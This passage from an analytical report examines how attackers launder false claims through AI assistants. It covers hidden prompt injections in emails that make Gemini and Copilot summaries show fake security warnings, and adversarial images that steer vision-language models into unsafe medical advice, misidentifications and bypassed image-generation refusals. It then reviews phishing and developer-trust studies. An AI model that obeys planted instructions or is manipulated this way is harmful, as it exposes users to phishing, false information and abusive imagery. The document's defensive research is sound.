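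A month earlier, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) had described several defences. One, which Google was still introducing, was software that detects planted instructions and filters out the content containing them. Another removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers, but it wouldn't catch a telephone number. After 0din published the attack, Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025).

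Gavish (2026), who works on AI security at Google, calls indirect prompt injection "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Gavish says further training has lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but gives no figures.

Figueroa sensibly recommends teaching people that Gemini's summaries are not security alerts. However, according to Google's help page, Gemini also displays real security notices when it finds malicious content, and may refuse to summarise an email that contains some. Users then have to tell a notice displayed by Google's software from a warning that Gemini wrote as part of a summary. Many probably don't know there is a difference.

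Figueroa also suggests scanning summaries for telephone numbers and urgent security language. Legitimate emails contain these too, so the scan would flag some accurate summaries. Removing invisible text before Gemini reads the email should cause fewer problems, since the recipient wouldn't have seen that text anyway. A similar measure stopped all 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo tested on coding agents. But removing invisible text would miss an instruction in ordinary type at the bottom of a long email, where few people would read it.

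In March 2026, the security company Permiso reported a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot. KnowBe4's *Attackers Can Trick AI Assistants Into Displaying Phishing Messages* (2026) describes an innocent-looking email containing a hidden or hard-to-notice instruction. Copilot's summary of the email then included an "Action Required" section that looked like a Microsoft security notification. The attacker could also get Copilot to add internal information from the recipient's organisation, which an ordinary phishing email would rarely contain.

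Permiso asked Copilot for summaries through a button in Outlook, through a chat pane in Outlook and in Microsoft Teams, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*. Copilot behaved differently in each, so a company that has tested one can't assume the others are safe.

In *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti told Underhill (2026) that the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the text became inside Copilot's interface. That may be right, but it seems to be Ahmeti's impression rather than a measurement of how recipients reacted.

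In the public record of the flaw, the false warning is a secondary problem. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) credits Ahmeti and gives a severity of 7.1 out of 10. The score is based on a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity, so it mostly reflects the risk of Copilot revealing private information. GCVE (2026) records that a US government assessment on 16 March found no exploitation. That was only three days after the flaw was published there, so it is little evidence of whether the flaw was exploited later.

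### Images that models and readers see differently

Someone who inspected either of those emails closely could have found the planted instruction, but the altered images that Zhang and colleagues tested at ETH Zurich, in their study of AI authority laundering, contain none. The attacker controls the image and sometimes the question submitted with it.

A vision-language model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the image depicts. The attacker starts with a source image, which readers will see, and chooses a target, which is the picture or phrase that the model should perceive instead. A program then adjusts the source to find the image x that maximises

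sum over i of similarity(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(target)), with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

Each fᵢ is a publicly available program that computes embeddings. The limit ε, usually 8 out of 255, keeps the picture looking much the same to a person. Zhang and colleagues used a simple technique from 2016 to show how little skill an attacker would need. They had no access to the inner workings of the commercial models, but images that fooled the public programs often fooled those models too.

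The six production models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The team also used Grok's account on X and, for some tests, related image-generation models. The table gives a main result from each of the seven case studies.

| Case study | What the altered image got the model to do | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Historical photographs | Call a real event fake | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
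| Unsafe advice | Say that an acne drug linked to birth defects is safe in pregnancy | Every time for five of the six models, never for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Identity | Mistake one celebrity for another that the attacker chose | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) |
| Explicit pictures | Make a cartoon version of a picture it would normally refuse | 70% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) to 100% (Grok's image model) |
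| Rules that differ by gender | Remove clothing from pictures of women, which it would normally refuse | 81% (Grok's image model) |
| Protection of public figures | Generate a picture of a celebrity, which it would normally refuse | 86% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
| Shopping | Recommend a $50 watch over a $440 one | All the models tested |

Zhang and colleagues summarise their identity and content-filter tests as success rates of 22% to 100%, but the two figures come from different tasks. The 22% is how often Gemini 3.1 Pro named the wrong celebrity that the attacker had chosen. In the same test, it failed to name the right celebrity 84.4% of the time. The 100% comes from a test in which Grok's image model accepted all the explicit pictures that the team had altered to resemble dolls.

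The identity test covered only four of the six models, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused to identify people in photographs. But when the team altered a screenshot of an article about the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models identified the person as Elon Musk in every attempt, even though the article named Ahn.

### One false death report, two questions

An attacker who also chooses the question can get a model to help with a story it would otherwise reject. Zhang and colleagues took a headline about a famous billionaire's death and altered the picture so that Grok would take it for a photograph of Elon Musk. Grok rejected the story when asked about the death, because nothing else supported it, but when asked only who the person was, it answered Elon Musk.

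Readers on X would see the headline, the question and the name together and might well conclude that Musk had died, although Grok had only identified the person it perceived in the picture. The scammers with the video advertisements similarly relied on people assuming that a link was safe when Grok had only told them where it came from.

A reader can sometimes expose such an attack by asking a different question. When the team asked what an altered article said about the person in it, the model read the headline, looked up the full article and named the right person. A longer answer can also reveal the attack. Grok 4.2 wrongly called the painkiller Tylenol unsafe in pregnancy because the altered picture resembled the acne drug, but its explanation mentioned the acne drug by name. When limited to a single sentence, its answer left that name out. Reverse image search is less reliable, since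 an altered photograph of Donald Trump brought up results about Musk on Google.

A careful viewer may notice the alterations as odd patterns in a large picture. In the identity test, the attack almost never produced the chosen name when ε was 4. Images that contain text are also harder to disguise, so the team had to raise ε to 32 for the medicine boxes.

These were experiments with no known victims, and Zhang and colleagues say such attacks may yet occur outside research. They didn't test whether people believed the answers. They reported their findings to xAI in February 2026 and say they received no response.

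### Public replies and private summaries

A public reply can mislead everyone who opens the thread. The attacker can see whether the attack worked and, if it didn't, ask again under another advertisement. But anyone else who sees the reply can post a warning, as Demir did on GitHub. Outsiders can also study the attack, which is how Guardio counted the accounts involved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms could spread retractions when an assistant's public claim turns out to be false.

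Normally only one person sees a false email summary, so nobody else can object to it. The attacker usually can't see the summary either, but can test the email on their own account before sending it. On X, the advertisement remained visible above Grok's reply. Summaries are meant to save people from reading the original, and in the Gemini attack even someone who read the whole email wouldn't have seen the instruction.

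Victims of a false summary would also be harder to find. Someone who gave a caller their password might never connect the theft with a summary they had read that morning, and only the company running the assistant could search for similar summaries. Google's statement that it had seen no such attacks is therefore useful, but it covered only this method and the period up to July 2025.

A security warning inside Gmail also seems more credible because Google knows whether a Gmail account has a security problem, whereas Grok has no special information about whether a website is safe. A private summary may therefore persuade a larger share of its readers than a Grok reply, which could offset its smaller audience.

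Suppose that 100,000 people read a malicious reply from Grok and one in 1,000 falls for it, producing 100 victims. Another attacker sends 10,000 emails. A tenth of the recipients ask for a summary, the attack inserts a false warning into 30% of those summaries, and 20% of the people who see the warning act on it. That makes 60 victims among the 300 people who saw the warning. These numbers are invented, and the email total depends heavily on the 20% rate. If people acted on the warning no more often than they fell for Grok's reply, the emails would probably produce no victims.

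## What phishing experiments show about authority and genuine senders

The 20% in that example and the earlier values of s and b were guesses. The nearest thing to measurements of them comes from research on phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Researchers and employers imitate these attacks with harmless emails and count how many people fall for them.

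These studies varied emails, so they can't measure b for a bot's comment. But they test two assumptions behind the idea that b is larger than s. The first is that people tend to follow requests in official-looking messages, and the second is that they are less careful with messages from senders they know.

### Two large studies that disagree

*Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reviews the phishing literature and adds a new study. Two of the studies it reviews reached opposite conclusions about authority.

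In *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) analysed nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a large UK public-sector organisation. Employees clicked more often on emails that used authority cues or pressed them to act quickly, and authority had the stronger effect.

In *Research Note—Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) sent phishing emails to 2,624 students at a university in the American Midwest, directing them to log in to a fake university portal. Students were less likely to log in when the email appealed to authority.

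| | Workplace study | Student experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About 62,000 employees | 2,624 students |
| Messages | Nine different emails from past simulations | One basic email in 64 versions |
| How authority varied | The researchers recorded which emails used it | The researchers added it to some versions and assigned versions at random |
| What counted as falling for it | Clicking | Entering login details |
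| Effect of authority | More people fell for it | Fewer people fell for it |

The workplace study had more than 20 times as many people, but it is weaker evidence about authority itself because it used only nine emails, which presumably differed in topic and much else. If the emails that invoked authority also happened to concern something employees cared about, such as their pay, an effect of the topic could be mistaken for an effect of authority. Sending the same nine emails to more people would not fix this.

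The student experiment randomly assigned students to different versions of an email with the same basic message. Wright and colleagues tested six techniques, which can be included or left out in 64 combinations, so about half the students probably saw an appeal to authority, with roughly 1,300 people in each group. The experiment is therefore a good test of one way of invoking authority in one email.

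Four of the other techniques made students more likely to comply, most of all "liking", a friendly message with familiar content. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* (Sommestad and Karlzén) gives response rates of 10.3% for liking and 9.1% for scarcity, which meant stressing that something was running out. With rates this low, authority can't have lowered the response rate by many percentage points.

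### Why authority might work in one setting and not another

Wright and colleagues explain their results in terms of self-determination, arguing that people are more vulnerable to a message that leaves them feeling they have a choice than to one that gives them orders. Employees may have responded differently because ignoring a manager's instruction can get them into trouble, while a student who ignores an administrator's email usually risks little.

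However, students don't always resist official senders. In an earlier experiment by Wright and Marett, 299 business students received a secret code and some training in internet security. Weeks later, an invented database administrator emailed to ask for the code, and 32% sent it. Every student got the same request, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have sent the code to someone without a title. Shi, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Lumen*, also cite work by Oliveira and colleagues in which authority was highly effective with younger and older internet users.

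The two large studies also measured different things, so perhaps an official-looking email gets people to click, but they become suspicious when a page asks for their password. A more recent experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, sent simulated phishing emails to staff at a German university hospital and recorded who started to use the fake login page. Staff were more likely to do so when the emails used authority, urgency, friendliness or the threat of losing something.

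For the hospital experiment, Tolsdorf and colleagues wrote 12 emails that combined these and other features in a balanced way, so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately. Across all staff, no single feature raised the chance of risky behaviour by more than 6.7 percentage points. This limit is approximate because, with only 12 emails, the estimate for one feature can still include some of the effect of particular combinations.

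Researchers may also mean different things by "authority". A message can name a senior person, imitate a department's style or give an order. Sommestad and Karlzén point out that real phishing emails often mention an authority in the subject line, whereas the student experiment put it in the body. They suggest that either attackers write their emails badly or researchers have not yet found an effective way to invoke authority.

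The topic of a message seems to matter more than its tone. In one experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén cite, a credit-card scam deceived 0.3% of its targets, while a scam about course registration deceived 37%. In another test they describe, people who really had missed a call found a fake missed-call notice more believable and paid less attention to the signs that it was false.

The triage bot's false reply would have this advantage because its reader has the crash that the page describes and is looking for a fix, so the reply would be persuasive even without an official tone. Overall, an official tone probably helps an attacker a little in many settings, especially workplaces, but it can also backfire. These studies don't support the assumption that people generally obey messages that look official.

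### What click rates leave out

Sommestad and Karlzén combined 48 papers and found that simulated phishing emails deceived 21% of people on average. This average is a poor estimate of b because the emails varied widely and some studies counted clicks while others counted stolen passwords. Of the 140 statistical tests they collected, 116 were about characteristics of the recipients, such as personality or experience, and most of those found nothing significant. Researchers have studied the messages much less. In *SoK*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022) reviewed 45 papers and found that effect sizes were almost never reported, so it is often unclear whether a significant result was large enough to matter.

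Hydari and colleagues show that raw click data can be misleading. They analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large research university between June 2016 and February 2020, covering 19,341 employees and 192,840 emails. Employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails, but in the campaigns that asked for a password, they entered one only 2.99% of the time.

Employees who clicked on one phishing email clicked on the next one 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of the repeated clicking came from lasting differences between people, some of whom are more likely to click on anything. Everyone who clicked also saw a page of safety advice. After adjusting for differences between people, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the advice raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

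A single value of b would hide the same kind of variation among readers. If a bot's endorsement persuades one reader in five, it may be fooling the same sort of person each time. A maintainer who is never fooled could then badly underestimate how many users are fooled.

An earlier click also had a larger effect when the next email was similar. The effect was about 4.1 points when the two emails shared no persuasive cues and 11.1 points when they used the same ones. People's mistakes seem partly tied to particular kinds of message. Training employees to spot suspicious emails may therefore do little to make them suspicious of a bot's comment, though Hydari and colleagues did not test this.

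Their data do not settle the disagreement about authority. They found that clicking an email with an authority cue raised the chance of a later click slightly less than clicking other emails did. This finding concerns what people do after a mistake, not whether authority caused it.

### A familiar sender

Anyone can write in an official tone, but a message from a known sender seems to come from a particular person or organisation. The sender's apparent identity matters more than tone for trust laundering, because the attacker can use the bot's name and may not need to sound official.

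A familiar sender's name can have a much larger effect than tone. In another experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén cite, 72% of recipients fell for an email that appeared to come from somebody they knew, and 16% fell for one that appeared to come from a stranger. Hydari and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Moody and colleagues sent 595 students a simulated phishing email from either a known or an unknown source. The known source made students more likely to click.

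Those two rates would make s 16% and b 72% in the earlier arithmetic. If readers saw only one version of the claim, an attacker would do better going through the trusted sender if attempts to use that sender succeeded more than 22% of the time. An agent that resisted four attempts in five would therefore make the direct route slightly more attractive. The break-even point was 10% in the invented example, where b was ten times s.

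These rates shouldn't be used as estimates for bots. An email from a friend gains credibility from a personal relationship, which nobody has with a triage bot. But a friend usually has no special knowledge of whether a file is safe, and a project's bot might seem to have it. The value of b also depends on how much developers trust bots in general.

Familiarity may also make people overconfident. In another study that Hydari and colleagues summarise, Wang, Li and Rao showed 600 people images of real and fake business emails and asked how confident they were in their judgements. People who found the emails familiar tended to be more overconfident. But in a survey of students, familiarity with the sender did not significantly predict whether they had failed to spot their most recent phishing email. That survey relied on memory, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the sender.

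All these experiments used senders who only appeared to be genuine, so people who check the sender carefully have some chance of noticing the deception. Vishwanath and colleagues surveyed 321 students targeted by a real phishing email and found that those who paid attention to its source and grammar were less likely to fall for it. Employees in focus groups run by Williams and colleagues likewise said they relied on whether the sender was authentic.

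That habit would not protect anyone from a bot that an attacker has influenced, because the bot really did post the comment and the comment's grammar is probably fine. Readers who check the account could even end up trusting the comment more than readers who don't.

### Warnings about forged senders

This distinction matters in email because a sender can put a false address on a message, which is called spoofing. To help mail services catch spoofing, the owner of a domain (the part of the address after the @) can publish a list of servers that may send its mail and have those servers sign each message. The owner can also tell mail services what to do with messages that fail these checks.

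In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) tested 35 popular mail services and got forged emails into the inboxes of 33. Only nine of the 35 ever displayed a warning. When the forged address belonged to one of the recipient's contacts, 25 services added that contact's real photograph, details or past emails, which made the forgery more convincing. One service displayed a green tick and the words "trusted address". Mail services may well have changed since then.

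Hu and Wang also tested whether a warning helps. They recruited 488 Yahoo Mail users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The participants answered questions about their email habits, were paid and had no reason to expect anything further. Ten days later, the researchers sent them an email that showed Mechanical Turk's support address as the sender. It said a message had been delayed and gave a link to find out why. Some participants also saw a text warning like those that mail services use for unverified senders.

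Without a warning, 46 of the 94 people who opened the email clicked on the link (48.9%), compared with 32 of 86 with a warning (37.2%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the warning had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight. A rough 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from a cut of 26 percentage points in the click rate to an increase of 3.

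The click rates are high partly because they leave out everyone who didn't open the email. Of the 176 people without a warning who could have received the email and whose opens the researchers could track, 46 (26%) clicked. Hu and Wang had good reason to count only people who opened the email, since nobody else could have seen the warning. But their 48.9% click rate isn't directly comparable with the 12.47% at the research university, which counts every email sent.

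The warning worked better in a separate test in which 425 people played an office worker and said how they would respond to screenshots of emails. It significantly reduced the number who said they would click on each of four phishing emails. People probably pay more attention when asked to consider emails one at a time, so a platform that tests a new label only in this way may overestimate how well it will work.

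These warnings appear only when the sender fails a check, so an authenticated bot comment would not trigger them. Neither would a phishing email from a colleague's hijacked account, because it comes from the colleague's real mail service. An attacker's comment can also reach people in an email that GitHub itself sends, because GitHub notifies them of new comments in discussions they follow. That email would correctly pass the checks on the sender's domain.

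### Warnings about the message itself

A mail service can also warn people when it recognises a particular message as phishing. Tolsdorf and colleagues tested such warnings along with other measures in a second experiment at the hospital. They targeted 7,044 email accounts across the two experiments.

| Measure | Reduction in use of the fake login page |
|---|---|
| Explicit phishing warning, or delivery to the spam folder | 81% to 94% |
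| Disabling the links in the email | 61% |
| "External" tag in both the subject line and the sender field | 58% |
| "External" banner | 53% |
| Warning page after a click | 44% |
| "External" tag in only one of those places | Weak and not significant |
| Hiding the sender's display name | Negligible |

The most effective measures require software that has already identified the email as phishing. A project that could recognise false comments this reliably could stop the bot from posting them instead of labelling them. The 81% to 94% range is therefore a poor guide to what labels could do about trust laundering.

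A permanent notice that a comment is AI-generated would be more like an "external" tag. Both show where a message came from, not whether it is true, and both appear on many harmless messages. The hospital results suggest that a prominent notice could help, but a small tag beside the bot's name might do very little. Even a prominent notice could lose its effect if people saw it on every comment. Hu and Wang found that a false warning also made people less likely to click on a legitimate email, and they worry that repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore real ones.

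Warnings can also draw attention to what they warn about. Sommestad and Karlzén describe a study in which a chief security officer told employees to ignore a phishing email, and many of them then clicked its link. The researchers thought the employees might have been curious and might not have known that a link alone can be dangerous. A maintainer who finds a malicious link in a bot's comment would do better to remove the link than to leave it there with a warning underneath.

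### From inboxes to issue pages

Click rates can differ widely even between two kinds of private message. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 university students a message from an invented person with a link to party pictures. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Spear Phishing Attacks* (2017), 20% of those who got it by email clicked, compared with 42.5% on Facebook. Curiosity was the most common reason people gave for clicking, and only 16% thought they might know the sender. If switching from email to Facebook can double the response, an email click rate is weak evidence of how many people would act on a GitHub comment.

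Some broader findings are more likely to carry over. People will probably find a bot's comment more convincing when it fits the problem they have, and their responses will probably vary a lot. Pressure should matter too. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which people doing several tasks at once became much worse at detecting phishing. A maintainer working through dozens of reports is in a similar position, although code review allows more time for thought than most email does.

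At the hospital, the chance that someone would fall for a phishing email dropped sharply about three days after it arrived, but a comment on an issue can stay visible for years. People who have the problem it describes find it through search, so an experiment that counts clicks for a few days would miss most of them.

The number of people an attacker can try to fool also depends on the goal. Tolsdorf and colleagues estimate that each hospital employee had a 6.5% chance of using the fake login page within 12 hours. At that rate, an attacker who delivers 69 such emails has a 99% chance of fooling at least one person. Similarly, a false "confirmed safe" under a download link gives the attacker another chance to infect someone with every new reader. If the attacker wants to get malicious code merged and only two maintainers could approve it, the same individual rate would give about a 13% chance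 of fooling at least one of them. That calculation treats the two as independent and ignores the code review, which should lower the chance further.

Reviewers also have better ways to check than email recipients do. An employee who gets a suspicious email can often do little more than inspect it or call the supposed sender, while a maintainer can read the proposed code and run it in isolation, as Demir did. But someone who only wants to install a repaired video converter may lack the skill or patience to do that, and so is closer to the hospital employee than to the maintainer.

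Public discussion should also help, because one person's objection can protect later readers. This may happen even with email. When Jansson and von Solms ran two weekly rounds of simulated phishing at a South African institution with 25,579 email users, risky responses fell by 42.63% from the first week to the second. The researchers had shown warnings to people who responded, but some of the drop may have come from users warning one another. On an issue page, everyone can see such a warning, as long as nobody has locked the discussion.

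A bot that gives verdicts is also more like a security tool than the sender of an email, and two of the laboratory experiments that Hydari and colleagues summarise deal with such tools. Nguyen and colleagues gave 438 students warnings based on other users' reports and varied the number of reports, who had made them and how accurate the system was. Accuracy had the largest influence on whether students followed the warnings, while the source of the reports had little effect by itself. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 865 people used a detector of phishing websites. They trusted it more appropriately when it was more accurate, but less appropriately when a mistake would have had more serious consequences.

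These results are encouraging because they suggest that people can consider how often a tool is right, not only whose name is on it. But participants in such experiments are told the tool's accuracy or can observe it through repeated use. Someone who finds a bot's comment through a search engine sees the account name but usually has no record of how often the bot has been wrong.

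## Whether developers trust bots

Developers who read a bot's comment usually already have an opinion of bots, even if they know nothing about that bot's record. Their opinion affects b, the chance that a reader acts on the bot's claim. Research on developers' trust in bots looks contradictory, partly because bots do different jobs. Some write code for people to review, while others check what people have written. The false "confirmed safe" reply came from a bot that was checking a stranger's report, but most of the studies are about bots that write code.

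### Early bots and their disguises

In 2016 Murgia and colleagues tested a bot that answered questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow. Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues (2020) report in *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* that developers rated the bot's answers more highly when it passed for a person than when it disclosed that it was a bot. They suggest that surprise may explain some of the difference, since users at the time expected to deal only with other people.

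Maintainers also sometimes rejected code that bots submitted. *An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development* (Erlenhov, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Leitner, 2020) describes an experiment in which Brown and Parnin's bot sent 52 pull requests to open-source projects. Maintainers merged two and later reversed both. The projects may not have wanted the changes from anyone, so this doesn't show that the bot's identity was the problem. When Marcilio and colleagues submitted automatically generated fixes by hand to projects that had already expressed interest, maintainers accepted 84% of 38 pull requests.

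For a while, the developers of Repairnator, a bot that repairs faulty programs, had it submit pull requests under a human profile to improve the chances that the requests would be accepted. Erlenhov and colleagues call this understandable but potentially harmful. In *Don't Disturb Me* (Wessel, Wiese and colleagues, 2021), four of 21 people interviewed about bots on GitHub named bots impersonating developers as a problem.

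The attackers who forged Dependabot's name in 2023 disguised a person's work as a bot's. Disguising a bot's work as a person's could also make sense. A maintainer may be wary of an unfamiliar bot that proposes a bug fix, yet barely look at a familiar one that updates components every week. Most of the developers whom Erlenhov and colleagues interviewed had no trouble trusting a bot with a simple, well-defined task, such as restarting a server.

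Wyrich and colleagues found no sign of prejudice when they added a bot to a team of 11 software engineering students for 41 days. The bot tidied code without changing what it did, for example by removing unused parts. The team accepted ten of its 14 pull requests and rejected none. Two of the four left open had accidentally exposed a real defect, and the team kept them as reminders to fix it. The students said they were neither more nor less critical of the bot than of one another. However, this was a small team of beginners reviewing simple changes, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts of their reviewing.

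### Two AI patches, one described as human

A more recent paper, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment that directly tested the effect of a label. The participants were 111 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, they compared two patches (small code changes meant to fix the flaw) and chose the better one.

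GPT-4o wrote one patch in each pair, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other. Both patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers also checked them by hand. After each choice, the researchers falsely told the participant that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, then let the participant switch. They varied whether they attributed the chosen patch to the person or to the AI.

The analysis covered 93 responses and excluded people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks. Each respondent made four choices, for a total of 372.

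| Participants | Switched when told their choice was AI-written | Switched when told their choice was human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 10 of 158 (6.3%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| Everyone | 32 of 186 (17.2%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |

Some people change their minds whenever they get a second look, which probably explains most of the switches away from supposedly human patches. The AI label raised the switching rate by about 11 percentage points. Participants still kept 83% of the patches they believed an AI had written.

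The professionals switched equally often under both labels. But they made only 28 choices under each label, too few to rule out an effect as large as the students', so the result doesn't show that experience removes the bias.

The experiment may also exaggerate how much authorship matters in ordinary work. Both patches were sound, so a participant who thought them about equally good could choose by authorship without risking a bad patch. A maintainer reviewing a single pull request has to decide whether it is good enough, and may be able to tell from the code alone.

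Participants explained each final choice, and in 73% of the explanations they didn't comment on who had written the patches. Most of these explanations repeated or added to the technical reasons for the original choice. Participants switched in 9% of the cases where they didn't comment on authorship and 19% of those where they did. In 36 explanations, participants said authorship had made no difference to them, and none of those participants had switched.

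People may not always notice what influences them, though. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites eye-tracking research in which every programmer looked at contributors' profile pictures while reviewing pull requests, but only 2% reported doing so. Some of the participants who never mentioned the label may still have taken it into account.

### What reviewers say they do

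Professionals in a larger study did report treating AI-written code differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking matching questions about pull requests by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. About 65% started with less trust in the AI-written ones, 24% trusted both equally and 11% trusted the AI-written ones more.

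| Respondents who said they | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve and note the doubt when one part remains uncertain | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block approval when one part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

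These differences are large, but the survey's design may have enlarged them. Respondents answered the human and AI versions of each question on the same page, always with the human version first, which encouraged them to contrast the two. They may also have pictured a colleague's careful change for the human version and a sprawling change for the AI version. Rahman and colleagues present the results as reviewers' own accounts of what they do, and don't claim that authorship alone caused the differences.

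In the same survey, 78% of respondents said the author's track record influenced their initial trust in human-written code. For AI-written code, 58% named the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32% named the reputation of the AI tool. An AI tool's reputation seems to matter less than the person responsible for it, at least when the tool is the author.

### Experiments in which the AI label hardly mattered

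Other experiments suggest a smaller bias than the survey did. According to Rahman and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. That study used an automated repair tool that predated modern language models. More recently, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, and found no statistical evidence that labelling the author as human or AI affected their decisions. More complicated code made developers more likely to accept a wrong revision.

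Butler and colleagues ran an experiment in which 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the commit message said the author had used AI and whether the author had a junior or a senior title. The AI statement had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty for AI use as large as the one found in an earlier study at a Chinese technology company. In that study, the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

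This result is limited evidence about bots. The AI label described a person who had used AI as a tool, so a human author was still responsible for the code. Some engineers may also have missed the label. They mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of written feedback on labeled code, compared with 7 of 236 on unlabeled code. And nearly all of the engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves.

Engineers did rate the same code as better, more readable and more secure when its supposed author had the senior title "Principal". They left about as many comments either way, so the title may not have changed how thoroughly they reviewed. But it works as an authority cue, and a familiar bot's name might have a similar effect, though Butler and colleagues did not test this.

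Evidence from real pull requests is also inconclusive. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reviews studies of how often maintainers accept agents' pull requests. Some find lower acceptance rates for agents than for people, while another finds higher rates for Claude and Codex. Many of the studies use the same GitHub dataset but select different agents and projects. Acceptance also depends on the quality and difficulty of the changes, so even a consistent gap would be weak evidence about trust.

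### Bots that check other people's code

*Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of bots as checkers, examined 1,194 GitHub projects for a year before and a year after each adopted a code review bot. These bots were simpler than today's AI reviewers. Nearly all the projects used Codecov or Coveralls, which comment on each pull request to report code coverage, the share of a project's code that its tests run.

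The researchers used a statistical model to look for a jump or a change in trend when the bot arrived. The model's estimates correspond to an immediate rise of about 10% in merged pull requests and a fall of about 15% in those closed without merging, after adjusting for factors such as how many pull requests the project received. Human discussion of merged pull requests rose slightly at first, then declined from month to month.

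Maintainers might have merged more pull requests because they trusted the bot, or because the pull requests had improved. The bots show contributors which lines their tests miss, so contributors can improve a pull request before a maintainer looks at it. The study also had no comparison group of projects without a bot, so something else that changed around the same time could have contributed.

To find out why the changes had happened, Wessel and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who had worked with such bots. Eight of them mentioned greater confidence in the process. One said that when the bot confirms a change, "the developer is more convinced that the change is useful and valid". Another thought people might have less to discuss because they had become "a bit overdependent on bots, in the sense you trust them too much". A third said people are less likely to argue with an automated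 message. This developer considered that an advantage, but it would be a disadvantage if the message were false.

The interviews are weaker evidence of overreliance than these remarks suggest. The researchers told the developers the main results before asking them to guess at the reasons, and only one of the 12 is quoted as worrying about too much trust. Some of the developers' confidence was also justified, because a coverage bot reports a measurement, which Romanchuk and Bondar would count as an observation. But the bot measures only whether the tests ran a line of code. A test can run a vulnerable line without detecting the vulnerability, so a developer who takes good coverage to mean that a change is valid is assuming something the bot didn't check.

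People can also stop reading bot comments altogether. One interviewee said developers pay less attention to repetitive coverage comments. Interviewees for Wessel and colleagues' *Don't Disturb Me* said developers miss important comments from people among the automated ones. A bot that posts constantly may therefore have little influence itself but still help an attacker by burying a warning like the one Demir defended in the myNetwork case.

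### Less is known about AI reviewers

The results for coverage bots may not apply to AI reviewers, whose output includes opinions as well as measurements. In the Microsoft study, 81% of the engineers used AI for code review at least occasionally, and 34% did so often or always. But Butler and colleagues did not ask whether the engineers accepted the AI's feedback. Someone can use an AI reviewer to find extra bugs without treating a clean review as proof that the code is safe.

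*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes a review system built from several agents, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without checking it. For example, an agent might link a pull request to the wrong issue. If the pull request's author approves the official-looking link, later agents summarise the change incorrectly and may assign it to reviewers with the wrong expertise. The argument is plausible, but it concerns a proposed system and is not a measurement of how people behave. The paper also cites research by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers eventually kept only 52% of an AI's code suggestions. People who accept AI output easily may therefore still reconsider it later, but that is too late for someone who has already installed malware.

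Alami and colleagues studied AI in the role of code reviewer through 16 interviews and simulated reviews in focus groups, according to a summary by Rahman and colleagues. Authors and reviewers are normally accountable to each other for the code, and the study found that an AI reviewer disrupts this. That is a good reason to keep a person responsible for each approval. The study focused on accountability and did not establish how often developers believe an AI reviewer that is wrong.

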